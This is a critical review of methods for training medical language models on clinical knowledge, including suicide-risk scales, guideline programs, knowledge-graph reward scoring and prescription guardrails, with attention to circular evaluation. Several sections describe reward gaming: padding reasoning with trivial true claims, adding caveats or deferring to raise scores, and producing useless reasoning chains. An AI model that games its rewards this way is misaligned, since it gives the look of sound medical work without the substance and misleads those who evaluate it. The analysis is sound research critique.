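Roy and colleagues report that ProKnow made the questions 89% safer. The figure appears to be the average fall in unsafe matches, which was between 86% and 91% for each of the four models. "Safer" therefore means that the questions contained fewer words from outside the list. The evaluation is again circular, because the method is partly optimised to match that list.

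The circularity is visible in the paper's ablation, an experiment that adds the scores one at a time. The fine-tuned T5 model began with 2.5 unsafe matches. Adding the tag-and-rank score and then the knowledge score left that number unchanged, and adding the lexicon score reduced it to 0.2. The two QG models followed the same pattern. This measure does not detect any safety gained by asking questions in a clinically sensible order.

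The models' baseline scores also differ between the ablation and the main results. T5 has 2.5 unsafe matches in one table and 2.0 in the other, and QG-LSTM has 1.6 and 1.167. The discrepancy matters more for rank error, which ProKnow cuts from 0.008 to about 0.0001 for T5 in the main results. In the ablation, T5's rank error is already 0.0001 before anything is added, so the tag-and-rank score contributes nothing. The journal version also gives a formula for unsafe matches that cannot exceed 1, so it cannot produce a score of 2.0.

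A more basic objection is that checking questions against a list of words does not separate dangerous questions from necessary ones. ProKnow avoids the question "Did you intend to indulge in risky behaviors?" because risky behaviours are not in the lexicon. The wording is clumsy, but risky behaviour is a sign of mania, and a clinician would want to ask the 26-year-old woman with a PHQ-9 score of 16 about it before anyone suggests an antidepressant.

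Questions about self-harm are an even clearer case. In a demonstration of the ProKnow chatbot, a simulated user writes that they have always suffered from depression, cannot get out of bed and cry out of the blue. The system correctly lists four PHQ-9 items that the message leaves unanswered: restlessness, appetite, concentration, and thoughts of death or self-harm. It then generates three "safe" questions about restlessness, diet and concentration, but none about self-harm. A clinician would regard that item as the worst of the four to miss, and neither rank error nor unsafe matches would count the omission. A single example cannot show whether the lexicon caused it.

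A fairer test would use a measure that played no part in training. Clinicians could rate the generated questions without knowing which system wrote them, but Roy and colleagues report no such ratings. Researchers who use language models to rate depression face a similar problem when the interview and the rating use the same criteria. In *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* (2025), participants also filled in the PHQ-9 themselves, so the researchers could compare the models' ratings with an independent measure.

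### Building a suicide-risk scale into a classifier

The same group also used a procedure to choose a label, an approach they call process knowledge-infused learning. Their main example is the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS). The US Food and Drug Administration considers this scale the gold standard for assessing suicide risk in clinical trials, according to *Reading Between the Signs* (2025). Clinicians may use it after a positive answer to the PHQ-9 question on self-harm.

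In *Process Knowledge-infused Learning for Clinician-friendly Explanations*, Roy, Zi and colleagues (2023) reduced the scale to six conditions. A post that meets a condition and all those above it receives the label in the right-hand column.

| Condition | Label |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Wish to be dead | Indication |
| 2. Non-specific active suicidal thoughts | Ideation |
| 3. Thoughts of a method, without intent to act | Ideation |
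| 4. Some intent to act, without a specific plan | Ideation |
| 5. A specific plan and intent | Behaviour |
| 6. An aborted or self-interrupted attempt | Attempt |

A language model turns the post and each condition into lists of numbers and measures the similarity S between them. Condition j counts as met if

S(post, condition j) ≥ θⱼ.

Only the thresholds θ₁ to θ₆ are learned at this stage of training, and the rule in the table specifies everything else. A clinician can therefore see which conditions the system marks a post as meeting and dispute any of them, which is much harder with an ordinary classifier.

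*Process Knowledge-infused Learning for Suicidality Assessment on Social Media* (Roy, Gaur and colleagues, 2022) tested an earlier version of the idea on posts by 448 Reddit users. Accuracy rose from 75% to 84% with the best model and from 50% to 67% with the worst. In the 2023 experiments, the gains over ordinary fine-tuning reached 14% for suicide risk and 23% for depression. But Text-Davinci-003, a general OpenAI model of the time, was more accurate than any of the trained systems on both tasks when the researchers asked it the scale's questions one by one. The benefit may come mostly from asking the right questions, and a large model can work through them without special training.

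The labels need more scrutiny than the accuracy. According to *Evaluating Reasoning LLMs for Suicide Screening with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2025), the scale classifies risk by the severity of suicidal thoughts, by intent and by previous attempts. Under the 2023 rule, a previous attempt counts only if the person also meets the other five conditions. The rule would therefore assign the label "ideation" to someone who stopped partway through an attempt last week, still has suicidal thoughts and says they have no plan now. A clinician would treat the recent attempt as a serious warning in itself.

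The two versions can also label the same post differently. In one 2022 example, a man writes that he has a gun in his lap. The system finds a wish to be dead, active suicidal thoughts and some intent to act, and labels the post "behaviour or attempt". Under the 2023 rule, those three findings give only "ideation". The depression task, by contrast, applies its label too readily. Any one of the nine PHQ-9 symptoms is enough, so someone whose only symptom is tiredness would be labelled depressed, despite scoring at most 3 on the real questionnaire. Even specialists evidently find it hard to encode a procedure faithfully.

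The experts who had helped to build the suicide-risk dataset found the system's explanations helpful 70% of the time, compared with 47% for explanations that highlight influential words. Agreement among the experts was good (0.72). Roy and colleagues told them that humans had written the system's explanations and that language models had written the others. They did this to control for bias, but it would tend to favour their own system, so the 23-point gap is unreliable. The experts' objections are more informative. They found that the system struggled to tell casual remarks from serious ones. For example, one user wrote about wanting to kill themselves out of boredom in class and described a real clinical problem much further down.

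### Turning guidelines into programs

More recent work starts from whole guidelines and uses larger models. In *MedGuideX*, Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a language model extract recommendations from US guidelines and turn each one into a decision tree, which then became a short computer program. The program takes facts about a patient, such as age or kidney function, and returns the guideline's recommendation. Shen and colleagues can invent as many patients as they like and run the program to get the answers.

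They also generate "what if" questions. For example, a made-up rule for starting lisinopril might depend on two risk factors, spironolactone and poor kidney function. With neither, the patient has a blood test within a month; with one, within a week; with both, the doctor first asks a specialist. A training question might say that a man has healthy kidneys and that the rule called for a test within a week, then ask what would change if his kidneys were failing. The model has to infer that he takes spironolactone, apply the change, and answer that his doctor should first ask a specialist.

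The model first learns to imitate worked answers to both types of question. It then undergoes reinforcement learning on the ordinary questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for an unreadable one. The average accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter model across four benchmarks rose from 53.3% to 58.8%. Training the model directly on the guideline text lowered the average to 48.5%, and letting it retrieve guidelines at answer time raised the average only to 54.1%. The benchmarks came from exams and real cases rather than from the programs, so this evidence is much less circular than ProKnow's.

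On one set of 897 diagnostic cases, training corrected 133 answers but made 55 correct answers wrong. Two physicians also compared the trained model's reasoning with GPT-5's on 30 cases, without knowing which was which, and preferred the trained model's in 77% of the judgements that were not ties. Both models had reached the correct diagnosis in all 30 cases, so the comparison cannot show which of them makes more dangerous mistakes.

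Training a model to follow a guideline can also make its answers less accurate. In *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning*, Bhatt and Zitnik (2026) trained a model on cancer guidelines, first with only the correct answers and then with the guideline's steps as well. Adding the steps raised adherence from 53.1 to 71.3 but cut accuracy from 78.0 to 64.0. One reason is that a path through a guideline may end at a test or an eligibility criterion, while the question asks for a treatment. Another is that several paths can be valid, and imitation teaches the model only one.

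Their solution, GUIDER, gives credit for the steps only when the answer is right:

reward = A + λ × A × G,

where A is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, G is the agreement between the model's steps and several plausible paths, and λ is 0.2. Accuracy rose to 82.5 and adherence to 73.5. On the same test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 70.0 and 67.2, though it had not trained on those guidelines. On RealMedQA, a set of realistic clinical questions, GPT-5.6 Sol was ahead, with 2.8 out of 5 against 1.9.

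GUIDER also shares ProKnow's weakness of matching words rather than meaning. It calculates G from the words that two paths share, so it finds no agreement between "start an ACE inhibitor" and "begin lisinopril", although lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor. It also discards common words, and standard lists of these include "not", so "potassium normal" and "potassium not normal" could count as a perfect match. Bhatt and Zitnik acknowledge that word overlap can miss equivalent steps, and suggest matching by meaning or having clinicians validate the matches.

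### When the patient does not fit the procedure

A blood pressure guideline might correctly recommend adding a drug for most people with a certain reading, but a good doctor would probably not add it for a 95-year-old with a few weeks to live. MedGuideX cannot learn this exception from its generated questions unless the guideline includes it, because the program's output is defined as the correct answer. The "what if" questions vary the patient but apply the same rule. GUIDER accepts different routes to an answer, but it judges them all against guideline paths. The main experiments for both methods measure accuracy, quality of reasoning or adherence, not whether the model sets the guideline aside when it should.

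Questionnaire systems have become somewhat more flexible. In *Learning When to Ask* (2025), a simulated clinician asks every item of a depression questionnaire and a trauma questionnaire word for word before asking follow-ups that it has learned to choose. The answers influence the reward, and uncertain or severe ones trigger extra questions. Because the questionnaire items are fixed, training cannot drop any of them, but the depression questionnaire is the PHQ-8, which omits the PHQ-9's question on self-harm, the most important item for safety. *AgentMental* (2025) describes a system that also works through the PHQ-8 topics and asks about the severity, frequency, duration and impact of each symptom. It moves on when it has enough information or reaches a set number of follow-ups. Both systems can adjust how long they spend on a topic, but that is different from stopping the questionnaire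 when someone discloses a plan for suicide.

To test whether a model departs from the usual procedure when it should, clinicians could write pairs of cases that are identical except for one fact that makes the procedure wrong. The cases where the procedure is right would need to be scored separately from those where it is wrong. If a guideline suits 95 patients out of 100, a model that always follows it will score 95% overall while failing all five who needed something else.

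## How can drug and physiology limits become a training signal?

Drug tables and laboratory ranges set limits, whereas guidelines and questionnaires set out steps to follow. The limits include which medicines are dangerous together and how much potassium the blood can safely hold. Abdullah, Cambria and Živković (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Alignment for Physiologically-Safe Clinical Language Models*, used these limits to train Mistral-7B, a small open model with 7 billion parameters. They wanted to prevent answers that state correct medical facts but recommend something the patient's body cannot tolerate.

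One approach merges DrugBank, UMLS and six other sources into a knowledge graph with about 847,000 concepts and 3.2 million links. Drugs make up less than 2% of the concepts, and clinical findings about 81%. The graph is used to train a graph neural network, which represents each concept by numbers that depend on the concepts linked to it. This network, together with a set of fixed limits, scores the language model's answers.

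### From eight answers to one preference pair

Training has five rounds, each with the same steps:

1. The model writes eight answers to each of 1,750 invented clinical scenarios.
2. Software finds the medical terms in each answer and links them to concepts in the graph. It drops terms it cannot link confidently, and terms that the text negates, as in "denies taking metformin".
3. The scorer gives each answer a number between 0 and 1.
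4. For each scenario, a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring answer become a preference pair.
5. The model trains on the 1,750 pairs, and the improved model writes the answers for the next round.

Because the pairs come from the model's own latest answers, they reflect its current mistakes. Crude errors become rarer over the rounds, and the later pairs differ in subtler ones. The average score difference between the two answers in a pair fell from 0.42 in the first round to 0.22 in the fifth.

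However, if all eight answers about lisinopril leave out the potassium test, one of them still becomes the example to imitate.

The linking step can also go wrong. When Abdullah and colleagues made the software ignore 10% of negations, so that "denies taking metformin" counted as taking it, the final safety score fell by 4.4 percentage points. Swapping 10% of terms for related but wrong ones lowered the score by 3.7 points.

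After training, the hospital runs the language model without the graph. This keeps the system simple and fast, but nothing checks an answer before someone reads it.

### The ORPO objective

The model learns from the pairs by odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) devised in *ORPO* for general-purpose models. When they used ordinary fine-tuning to train a small model only on the preferred answers in a dataset, the rejected answers also became more probable, because the usual loss rewards the good answer but doesn't penalise the bad one.

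ORPO adds that penalty:

loss = L_SFT + λ × L_OR.

L_SFT is the ordinary next-word loss on the better answer, and λ is the weight of the penalty. To calculate L_OR, the program first converts the model's probability for each answer into odds:

odds(y) = P(y) / (1 − P(y)).

Here P(y) is a typical probability per word or part of a word, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage. The penalty is then

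L_OR = −log σ(log [odds(better) / odds(worse)]),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the sigmoid function, turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Suppose the model gives the better answer a probability of 0.2 and the worse one 0.4. The odds are 0.25 and 0.67, their ratio is 0.375, and L_OR is 1.30. If training reverses the two probabilities, the ratio rises to 2.67 and L_OR falls to 0.32. The training signal is strongest while the worse answer is more probable, and fades once the better one is.

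Direct preference optimisation normally needs a separate round of fine-tuning first and a frozen copy of the model for comparison. ORPO needs only one training step and one model, which makes five rounds more practical. Abdullah and colleagues raise λ from 0.12 in the first round to 0.20 in the last, and add a small third term based on the knowledge graph.

Nothing in ORPO itself is medical, so the safety of the result depends on the scorer.

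### Scoring an answer

The scorer multiplies three terms:

s = S_hom × σ(S_path) × (1 − P_int).

S_hom covers homeostasis, the body's ability to keep quantities such as potassium within a safe range. It averages one function per limit, each of which falls as the answer goes further beyond the normal range. S_path measures how well the graph connects the concepts in the answer through chains of up to three links. P_int is the severity of the worst interaction between any two drugs in the answer, on a scale from 0 (no interaction) to 1.

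Suppose the man with heart failure is taking spironolactone, his potassium is already high, and his doctor asks what to do about his blood pressure. One answer is "Add lisinopril to the spironolactone." Another is "Repeat the potassium test before starting lisinopril." With invented but plausible values, they score

0.30 × 0.80 × (1 − 0.70) = 0.072

and

0.95 × 0.90 × (1 − 0) = 0.855.

Abdullah and colleagues count an answer as safe if it scores above 0.85, so the second just passes.

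Multiplying the three terms allows a single serious danger to give an answer a low score. Suppose an answer scores 0.95 for physiological limits and 0.90 for its connections but combines two drugs with an interaction severity of 0.90, which makes the third term 0.10. The product is 0.086, far below the threshold. A plain average would be 0.65, which might be higher than the score of a harmless but vague answer. In the experiments, training with the product gave a final safety score of 90.8%, compared with 86.2% for the plain average and 88.4% for the lowest of the three terms. However, this comparison favors the product because the safety score is itself based on it.

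S_hom averages the scores for the individual limits, so this protection doesn't extend to them. Suppose there are ten limits and an answer completely violates the one for potassium but meets the other nine. S_hom is then 0.9. If the connections score 0.95 and there is no drug interaction, the total is 0.855 and the answer passes. Using the lowest score instead of the average would fix this.

A bigger problem is that the printed algorithm takes its medical terms only from the answer. The chatbot's original reply to the man, about the cough and the dizziness, named only one drug, lisinopril, so it would receive no interaction penalty even though he takes spironolactone. The formula can also penalize better advice. If the second answer above also suggested reducing the spironolactone, it would name both drugs, and the same penalty of 0.70 would cut its score from 0.855 to 0.26. The code may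 use the patient's details in a way the paper doesn't describe, but a hospital would need to check.

A model can also learn to raise its score without becoming safer. Abdullah and colleagues warn that it might name a class of drugs instead of a specific drug, add a caveat while keeping the dangerous recommendation, or defer to a doctor more often. A search for interactions between named drugs might miss "add an ACE inhibitor", which is no safer for this man than "add lisinopril".

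### Results

Abdullah and colleagues built the Clinical Safety Benchmark from 2,500 invented scenarios and kept 500 for testing. The table shows three measures. The safety score is the share of answers that the graph-based scorer rates above 0.85. The rule-engine score is the share that trigger no alert in a program of fixed rules on contraindications and physiological limits. For the last column, physicians looked for physiologically impossible statements, which the paper calls hallucinations.

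| Method | Safety score | Rule-engine score | Hallucinations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 58.4% | 54.6% | 23.7% |
| ORPO with human preferences | 69.5% | 65.2% | 14.1% |
| Fine-tuning with a rule check on each answer | 76.1% | 82.4% | 9.8% |
| Fine-tuning with self-correction | 79.4% | 83.7% | Not rated |
| GPT-4 with five worked examples | 80.6% | 78.2% | Not rated |
| Graph-scored ORPO, five rounds | 90.8% | 86.4% | 5.1% |

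The new method beat plain ORPO by more than 21 points on both automatic scores. The 95% interval for its hallucination rate is wide, from 2.2% to 11.3%, because the physicians reviewed only 100 answers from each method.

However, the two ORPO models differ in several ways. The plain version learned from 5,000 human preferences, while the new one learned over five rounds from graph-scored answers to the benchmark's own training scenarios. Human preferences may also be a poor guide to safety. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared about 5,200 preference votes on clinical answers with clinicians' safety ratings. In 46% of cases, the clinicians rated the preferred answer no higher for harmlessness than the rejected one.

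Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 1,750 scenarios gave a safety score of 71.8%, so familiarity with the benchmark explains little of the gain. To help separate the causes, each ablation in the rows below changes one part of the full method.

| Change to the full method | Safety score | Loss in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No graph-based scoring | 74.6% | 16.2 |
| Simple rules in place of the graph-based scorer | 77.4% | 13.4 |
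| No repeated rounds | 79.3% | 11.5 |
| No body limits (S_hom) | 82.1% | 8.7 |
| No interaction penalty (P_int) | 84.3% | 6.5 |
| No path score (S_path) | 86.9% | 3.9 |

Both the scorer and the repeated rounds matter, at least as measured by the scorer itself. The physiology limits and the interaction penalty contribute more than the learned path score, and they are also the easiest parts for a pharmacist to inspect.

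In the rule-check baseline, a program tests each answer against DrugBank rules and makes the model try again if it finds a problem, up to three times. The self-correction baseline does the same but also gives the model a description of the problem. About one answer in six still triggered an alert. A hospital could withhold those answers and send the questions to a pharmacist, but the study's safety score gives no credit for declining to answer. The comparison therefore omits the main advantage of checking answers when the model produces them.

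The new model still failed in 46 of the 500 cases (9.2%), and about 20 of those failures (about 4% of all cases) were moderate to severe. Abdullah and colleagues attribute most of the failures to gaps in the graph, interactions involving several organ systems, and missing information about how a patient's condition changes over time. But the percentages they give for these causes match an appendix table of 332 errors in the training and validation scenarios, so the causes of the 46 test failures remain unclear. Abdullah and colleagues recommend adding an answer-time check before any high-risk use.

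### How independent is the evidence?

The safety score is circular because the same scorer selected the training pairs and graded the test outputs. Abdullah and colleagues acknowledge this and add the rule engine as an independent measure. The engine shares no parameters with the graph-based scorer, and the model did not train on the engine's verdicts.

But the scorer and the rule engine both draw on DrugBank. If DrugBank lacked a dangerous interaction between two drugs, the scorer would not penalise answers that combined them, the model could learn to recommend the combination, and the rule engine would pass it. The study's drug-interaction detection test, on which the new model scored 91.6% and plain ORPO 72.8%, has a similar weakness because it relies partly on rule-based matching. These measures can detect a model that exploits quirks of the neural network, but not a mistake that all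 the checks share.

The results also give a rough idea of how much a method gains from a familiar scorer. Most methods scored 2 to 5 points lower on the rule engine than on the graph-based scorer. The two baselines that had used the rule engine while answering scored higher on it, by 6.3 points for the rule-check baseline and 4.3 points for the self-correction baseline. The new model led these two by 14.7 and 11.4 points on its own graph-based scorer. It still led on the rule engine, which favored them, but only by 4.0 and 2.7 points, about three-quarters less.

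The ranking of methods depends on the scorer, contrary to what Abdullah and colleagues claim. On the safety score, the rule-check baseline ranks below GPT-4 given five examples, but on the rule-engine score it ranks above it.

Agreement with clinicians would be better evidence that the scorer measures safety. The paper reports a kappa of 0.91 between the scorer and clinicians on 200 answers, but kappa calculated from a table in its appendix is about 0.37. The table divides the answers into ten groups by score. Only the top three groups average above the 0.85 threshold, so about 30% of answers would pass, yet clinicians judged 61% of all the answers safe. The scorer would therefore reject roughly a third of all the answers even though clinicians considered them safe. Each group should contain 20 answers, but the table also shows clinicians judging 8.5% of the lowest group safe, which would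 be 1.7 answers.

The physicians' ratings are the only evidence that does not depend on DrugBank or the scorer. Five physicians rated 600 answers without knowing which method had produced them, with three physicians rating each answer. The fall in hallucinations from 14.1% to 5.1% is encouraging, but 100 answers per method is a small sample. The difference between the new model and the rule check, 5.1% against 9.8%, amounts to about five answers and could easily be due to chance.

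These percentages are also hard to explain. A rate of 5.1% is impossible with 100 answers, and with 300 separate ratings it would require 15.3 of them. Excluding a few answers could produce the two main figures, since 5 out of 98 is 5.1% and 14 out of 99 is 14.1%, but the paper mentions no exclusions. Exclusions also wouldn't explain its 0.4% rate for critical hallucinations, which is less than one answer in 100.

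The appendix does not explain how the percentages arose. The paper says it reports hallucination rates only for the six methods that physicians rated, but the appendix gives rates for dozens of other versions of the model. In one table, the rate falls from 6.4% to 4.2% as the scorer's threshold rises from 0.80 to 0.90. Raising the threshold cannot change the physicians' ratings, so these figures seem to come from some other calculation. The version without physiology limits has a rate of 8.7% in one table and 9.4% in another. The 5.1% figure is provisional until the individual ratings are public.

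The benchmark also has limits. Experts wrote its scenarios from textbook patterns, and 63% of them involve drug interactions, contraindications or body limits, which are the dangers the scorer was built to find. To guard against leakage, Abdullah and colleagues had clinicians write the test scenarios without seeing the training material, and they withheld 15% of the graph's drugs from training. When they added abbreviations, removed laboratory results and reordered sections in the test scenarios, the safety score fell to 84.2%. The benchmark used no real patient records, and real notes are longer and messier.

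The claim to outperform GPT-4 also provides little evidence of how the model compares with current ones, because GPT-4 came out in 2023 and this study appeared in August 2026. Despite its age, GPT-4 with five examples scored higher on general medical questions, at 79.1% to 75.2%.

A test from outside the team would be more convincing. *RxSafeBench* (2025) contains 2,443 simulated consultations built from a separate database of 6,725 contraindications and 28,781 drug interactions. The models tested on it performed worst when the conversation only implied a risk, such as when a patient mentioned a symptom of kidney disease but not the diagnosis. The benchmark would be an independent check only if its database does not repeat DrugBank's mistakes.

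### Including the patient in the signal

In *MedGuardBench*, Khosravi, Wen and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem of judging an answer without information about the patient. They train a guardrail, a model that judges prescriptions. It takes a patient profile with 20 fields, including age, kidney function, allergies and current drugs, then classifies the prescription as safe or unsafe and identifies the risks from a list of 17.

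A language model wrote the 5,001 cases, which cover 87 drugs, using facts from Drugs.com and DrugBank. Medical students checked about a tenth of them. After fine-tuning, the guardrail is trained further with reinforcement learning. It generates eight answers to each case, and a program compares them with the correct verdict and risks. The heaviest penalty is for calling an unsafe prescription safe. A wrong verdict also cuts the credit for naming risks to a quarter.

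Khosravi and colleagues tested the guardrails on 11 drugs that had not appeared in training. The results depended heavily on the starting model.

| Starting model | Unsafe prescriptions caught, before and after the reward | Safe prescriptions wrongly flagged, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.4%, 95.5% | 24.6%, 12.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 96.3%, 98.4% | 16.9%, 28.3% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 95.3%, 98.4% | 15.4%, 40.1% |

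With the reward, ShieldGemma-2B caught about three more unsafe prescriptions in every 100, but it also flagged about 25 more safe ones. That many false alarms would cause alert fatigue. The same reward made Qwen3-4B less cautious, so it missed more unsafe prescriptions and raised fewer false alarms.

Khosravi and colleagues got more reliable results with another form of training, which taught the models to write out how each risk applied to the patient before giving a verdict. With this method, Qwen3-14B caught 96.0% of unsafe prescriptions and wrongly flagged 7.2% of safe ones. Giving the model a ready-made checklist in the prompt did not have the same effect.

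The test drugs were new, so the models could not succeed by memorising particular prescriptions. But the test cases came from the same databases as the training cases, so an error in those databases could affect both. On real patient records, the guardrails found most of the hazards defined by rules, but only 27% to 41% of the risks they flagged counted as hazards under those rules.

### Deliberate errors and personal limits

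In *Syndrome, Synergy, and Safety*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) built preference pairs for traditional Chinese medicine, which has lists of herbs that practitioners must never combine. They took prescriptions that had passed a rule checker and human review, and added a forbidden herb to each to make the rejected answer. This gave them about 37,000 pairs without any new human ratings. The rules are exact, so they are a good test of whether a model can learn a prohibition from preference pairs, whatever the medical merit of the lists.

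The training worked only partly. Chen and colleagues tested the models on 53 prompts designed to provoke forbidden combinations and judged the outputs with the same rule checker. LLaMA-3.1-8B's violation rate fell from 11.5% to 3.8%, but Gemma-2-9B's rose from 13.2% to 18.9%. They suggest that the added herbs made the bad answers too obvious, so the models did not learn to avoid subtler violations. They conclude that for fixed rules, checking the finished prescription is simpler and more reliable than training.

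Developers also have to decide how to penalize an answer that contains several dangers. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) describes a reward with two groups of safety penalties, where only the worst failure in each group counts. In one group, the penalty is 3 points for a contraindicated recommendation and 2 for a hallucination, so an answer with both loses 3. This avoids punishing one underlying mistake twice, but it also means the model gets no extra penalty for inventing a fact in an answer that already contains a contraindicated recommendation. The automatic evaluator reuses six of the eight training penalties, which is another case of circular evaluation.

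All these methods need a sensible limit, and the right limit can vary between patients. A potassium level that only needs watching in one person may rule out a new drug in another. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RES-MR*, try to learn a personal limit. Their method separates each drug's expected benefit from its risks, then uses the patient's records to estimate how much risk is acceptable. A fit young person with high blood pressure might receive more aggressive treatment than a frail older one. During reinforcement learning, recommendations that exceed the personal limit lose reward, and clipping stops the reward from becoming unbalanced. Personal limits are more realistic than a number in a table, but harder for a pharmacist to check. If they rely on past prescriptions, years of poor treatment could also look like a tolerance of risk.

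Other systems treat every interaction alike. *Fine-grained List-wise Alignment for Generative Medication Recommendation* (2025) trains a model to match doctors' past prescriptions while avoiding harmful pairs of drugs. Its interaction graph marks each pair 1 if a harmful interaction is known and 0 if not, without distinguishing interactions by severity or need for monitoring. *From Scores to Safe Sets* (2026) proposes enforcing safety limits as hard constraints when the system chooses the final set of drugs, rather than relying on the model to have learned them in training. But banning every pair marked 1 could also rule out useful combinations, such as lisinopril with spironolactone.

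## Can training reward sound medical reasoning as well as the right answer?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers often reward only the answer. Suppose the man who takes lisinopril with spironolactone faints, and the correct diagnosis is high potassium. One answer bases this diagnosis on his poor kidney function and the fact that both drugs raise potassium. Another bases it on an invented blood test result. If the reward is 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one, both answers get 1, so training reinforces the invention as strongly as the sound reasoning. On a question with four options, even a blind guess gets the full reward a quarter of the time.

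*MedCEG* (Mu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares its own model with AlphaMed-8B, whose developers rewarded it only for correct answers. Both scored 75.4% on MedQA, a set of questions based on the US medical licensing exam. Three language models rated the reasoning behind 2,000 of each medical model's correct answers, apparently on a 10-point scale. AlphaMed scored 0.98 for logical coherence, while the MedCEG model averaged 8.64 across five criteria. The two models learned from different data, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

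### Scoring each claim against a graph

A program can look up the steps of an argument in a knowledge graph, which is much cheaper than asking a doctor to read them. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Lung-R1*, built a graph of lung disease with 59,038 concepts and 164,308 links. They first fine-tuned models on 11,578 questions generated from the graph and 3,569 patient records, all with written-out reasoning. Then they used reinforcement learning with the reward

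R = 0.50 × diagnosis + 0.25 × graph support + 0.25 × path consistency.

The diagnosis part is a mark from 0 to 5, divided by 5. Path consistency is the share of reasoning steps that use a valid kind of link in the right direction. The remaining part is

graph support = (supported claims + 0.5 × partly supported claims) / all claims.

Suppose an answer makes eight claims, of which the graph supports five, partly supports two and does not support one. Its graph support score is (5 + 1)/8 = 0.75. If the model adds eight true but trivial claims, such as "pneumonia can cause a cough", the score rises to (13 + 1)/16 = 0.875, even though the unsupported claim has not been corrected.

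This term doesn't penalise omission either, because it contains no list of what the answer should have said. Suppose one of the five supported claims is that the patient's breathing is failing. If the model replaces it with the remark about coughing, the score is still 0.75. An answer consisting of a single supported claim scores a perfect 1. Path consistency has the same weakness. The diagnosis part can catch an omission only if it changes the diagnosis.

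Padding can strongly influence training even though it raises the total reward by only 0.03, compared with 0.10 for one more mark for the diagnosis. Zeng and colleagues use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to the same question and training favours those that beat the group's average. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four answers give the same diagnosis and only one is padded, the padded answer gets about +1.7 and the others about −0.6, however small the original bonus was. Once a model usually gets the diagnosis right, padding could therefore become one of the main things it learns. Zeng and colleagues do not report the number of claims per answer, which would show whether this happened.

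The weights can also favour a wrong diagnosis over a correct one. An answer with mostly wrong diagnoses earns 1 mark out of 5 for diagnosis, which contributes 0.10 to the reward, but perfect scores for its reasoning would bring the total to 0.10 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.60. An answer with a perfect diagnosis but no valid reasoning would receive only 0.50.

### Scoring what the reasoning should include

A scorer can penalise omissions only if it has a reference that lists the essential findings. Mu and colleagues built one for each of about 10,000 difficult cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote an explanation for each case, which they kept only if it reached the correct answer. Three other models converted the explanation into triples, and the researchers kept those that at least two models had extracted. A program then worked backwards from the diagnosis, keeping the evidence that led to it and removing shortcuts,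 such as a direct link from A to C when A leads to B and B leads to C.

During training, the model's reasoning receives three scores against this reference:

- Node coverage measures how closely the model's concepts match each essential concept.
- Structural correctness is the share of the reference links that the model states.
- Chain completeness is the share of the reference links that join up into the largest connected piece of its reasoning.

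Suppose the reference for the man who fainted has four links: spironolactone raises potassium, lisinopril raises potassium, high potassium disturbs the heart's rhythm, and a disturbed rhythm causes fainting. If the model leaves out the third link, it states three of the four, so structural correctness is 0.75. But the two links about drugs no longer connect to the one about fainting, so the largest connected piece has only two of the four links and chain completeness falls to 0.50.

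MedCEG therefore penalises omissions but not extra claims. If the model adds the false claim that paracetamol also raises potassium, none of the three scores falls. Combining this kind of score with Lung-R1's would penalise both faults, just as the revised NOHARM study combines precision and recall. All links would still count equally, whereas a clinician who writes the criteria can give more weight to a dangerous omission.

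The reference explanations are also incomplete. Mu and colleagues checked 1,000 of them against the published cases they came from, using a method similar to that of *MedCaseReasoning* (2025), which grades how many of the reference reasons for a diagnosis a model's output includes. The explanations contained 82% of the key reasons, so a model trained on them is not penalized for leaving out the other 18%.

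Kansal and Jha generate each question from a path through their graph and reward the model for mentioning the concepts on that path:

path reward = 1.2 × coverage + 0.3 if at least two of the path's words appear,

where coverage is the share of the path's words found in the reasoning. The maximum is 1.5, and repetition reduces it. A correct answer adds 0.1 and a wrong one subtracts 1.

This reward, like GUIDER's, compares words and ignores how the reasoning connects them. If the path links spironolactone, potassium and arrhythmia, the sentence "Spironolactone lowers potassium, which prevents arrhythmia" earns the full 1.5 for coverage, although it is dangerously false. A wrong answer that mentions every word on the path receives 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, while a correct answer that mentions none receives 0.1. A correct answer with full coverage still does best, at 1.6.

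Kansal and Jha saw reward gaming in practice. When they rewarded the quality and length of the model's thinking, training was often unstable and the model learned to produce useless chains of reasoning. With a reward for similarity to an expert-style explanation, the model learned to copy the style instead. They chose the path reward because it worked better with the reward for correct answers than either alternative did.

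A path through a graph isn't always medically sound, as the sample question in their paper illustrates. In it, a man has a tumour that causes diarrhoea, and his antibody levels are low. The answer marked correct is that he is losing protein through his gut, partly because of overactive complement, a group of immune proteins. But two of his complement proteins are at normal levels, which makes that explanation doubtful. Training on such questions rewards a model for repeating it.

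### How much the rewards add

All three methods fine-tune the model before applying the graph-based reward, so the useful comparison is between the fine-tuned model and the final one.

| Model and test | Fine-tuning only | With the reward as well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lung-R1 14B: diagnosis from 300 patient records, out of 5 | 4.3575 | 4.3583 |
| Lung-R1 14B: 250 open questions, out of 5 | 4.298 | 4.416 |
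| Lung-R1 14B: 250 multiple-choice questions | 67.2% | 67.6% |
| MedCEG 8B: average of three benchmarks similar to its training data | 53.2% | 56.9% |
| MedCEG 8B: average of three other benchmarks | 61.9% | 64.5% |
| Kansal and Jha's 14B model: 3,675 questions from the same graph | 76.0% | 83.6% |

The MedCEG figures are unweighted averages of the benchmark scores. The paper reports 58.6% and 64.1% for the final model, which do not match those scores.

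The gain was largest where the questions came from the same graph as the reward, and almost zero for diagnosis from real patient records. The models and rewards differ too much for a controlled comparison, but this pattern strengthens the suspicion that Kansal and Jha's result reflects circular evaluation.

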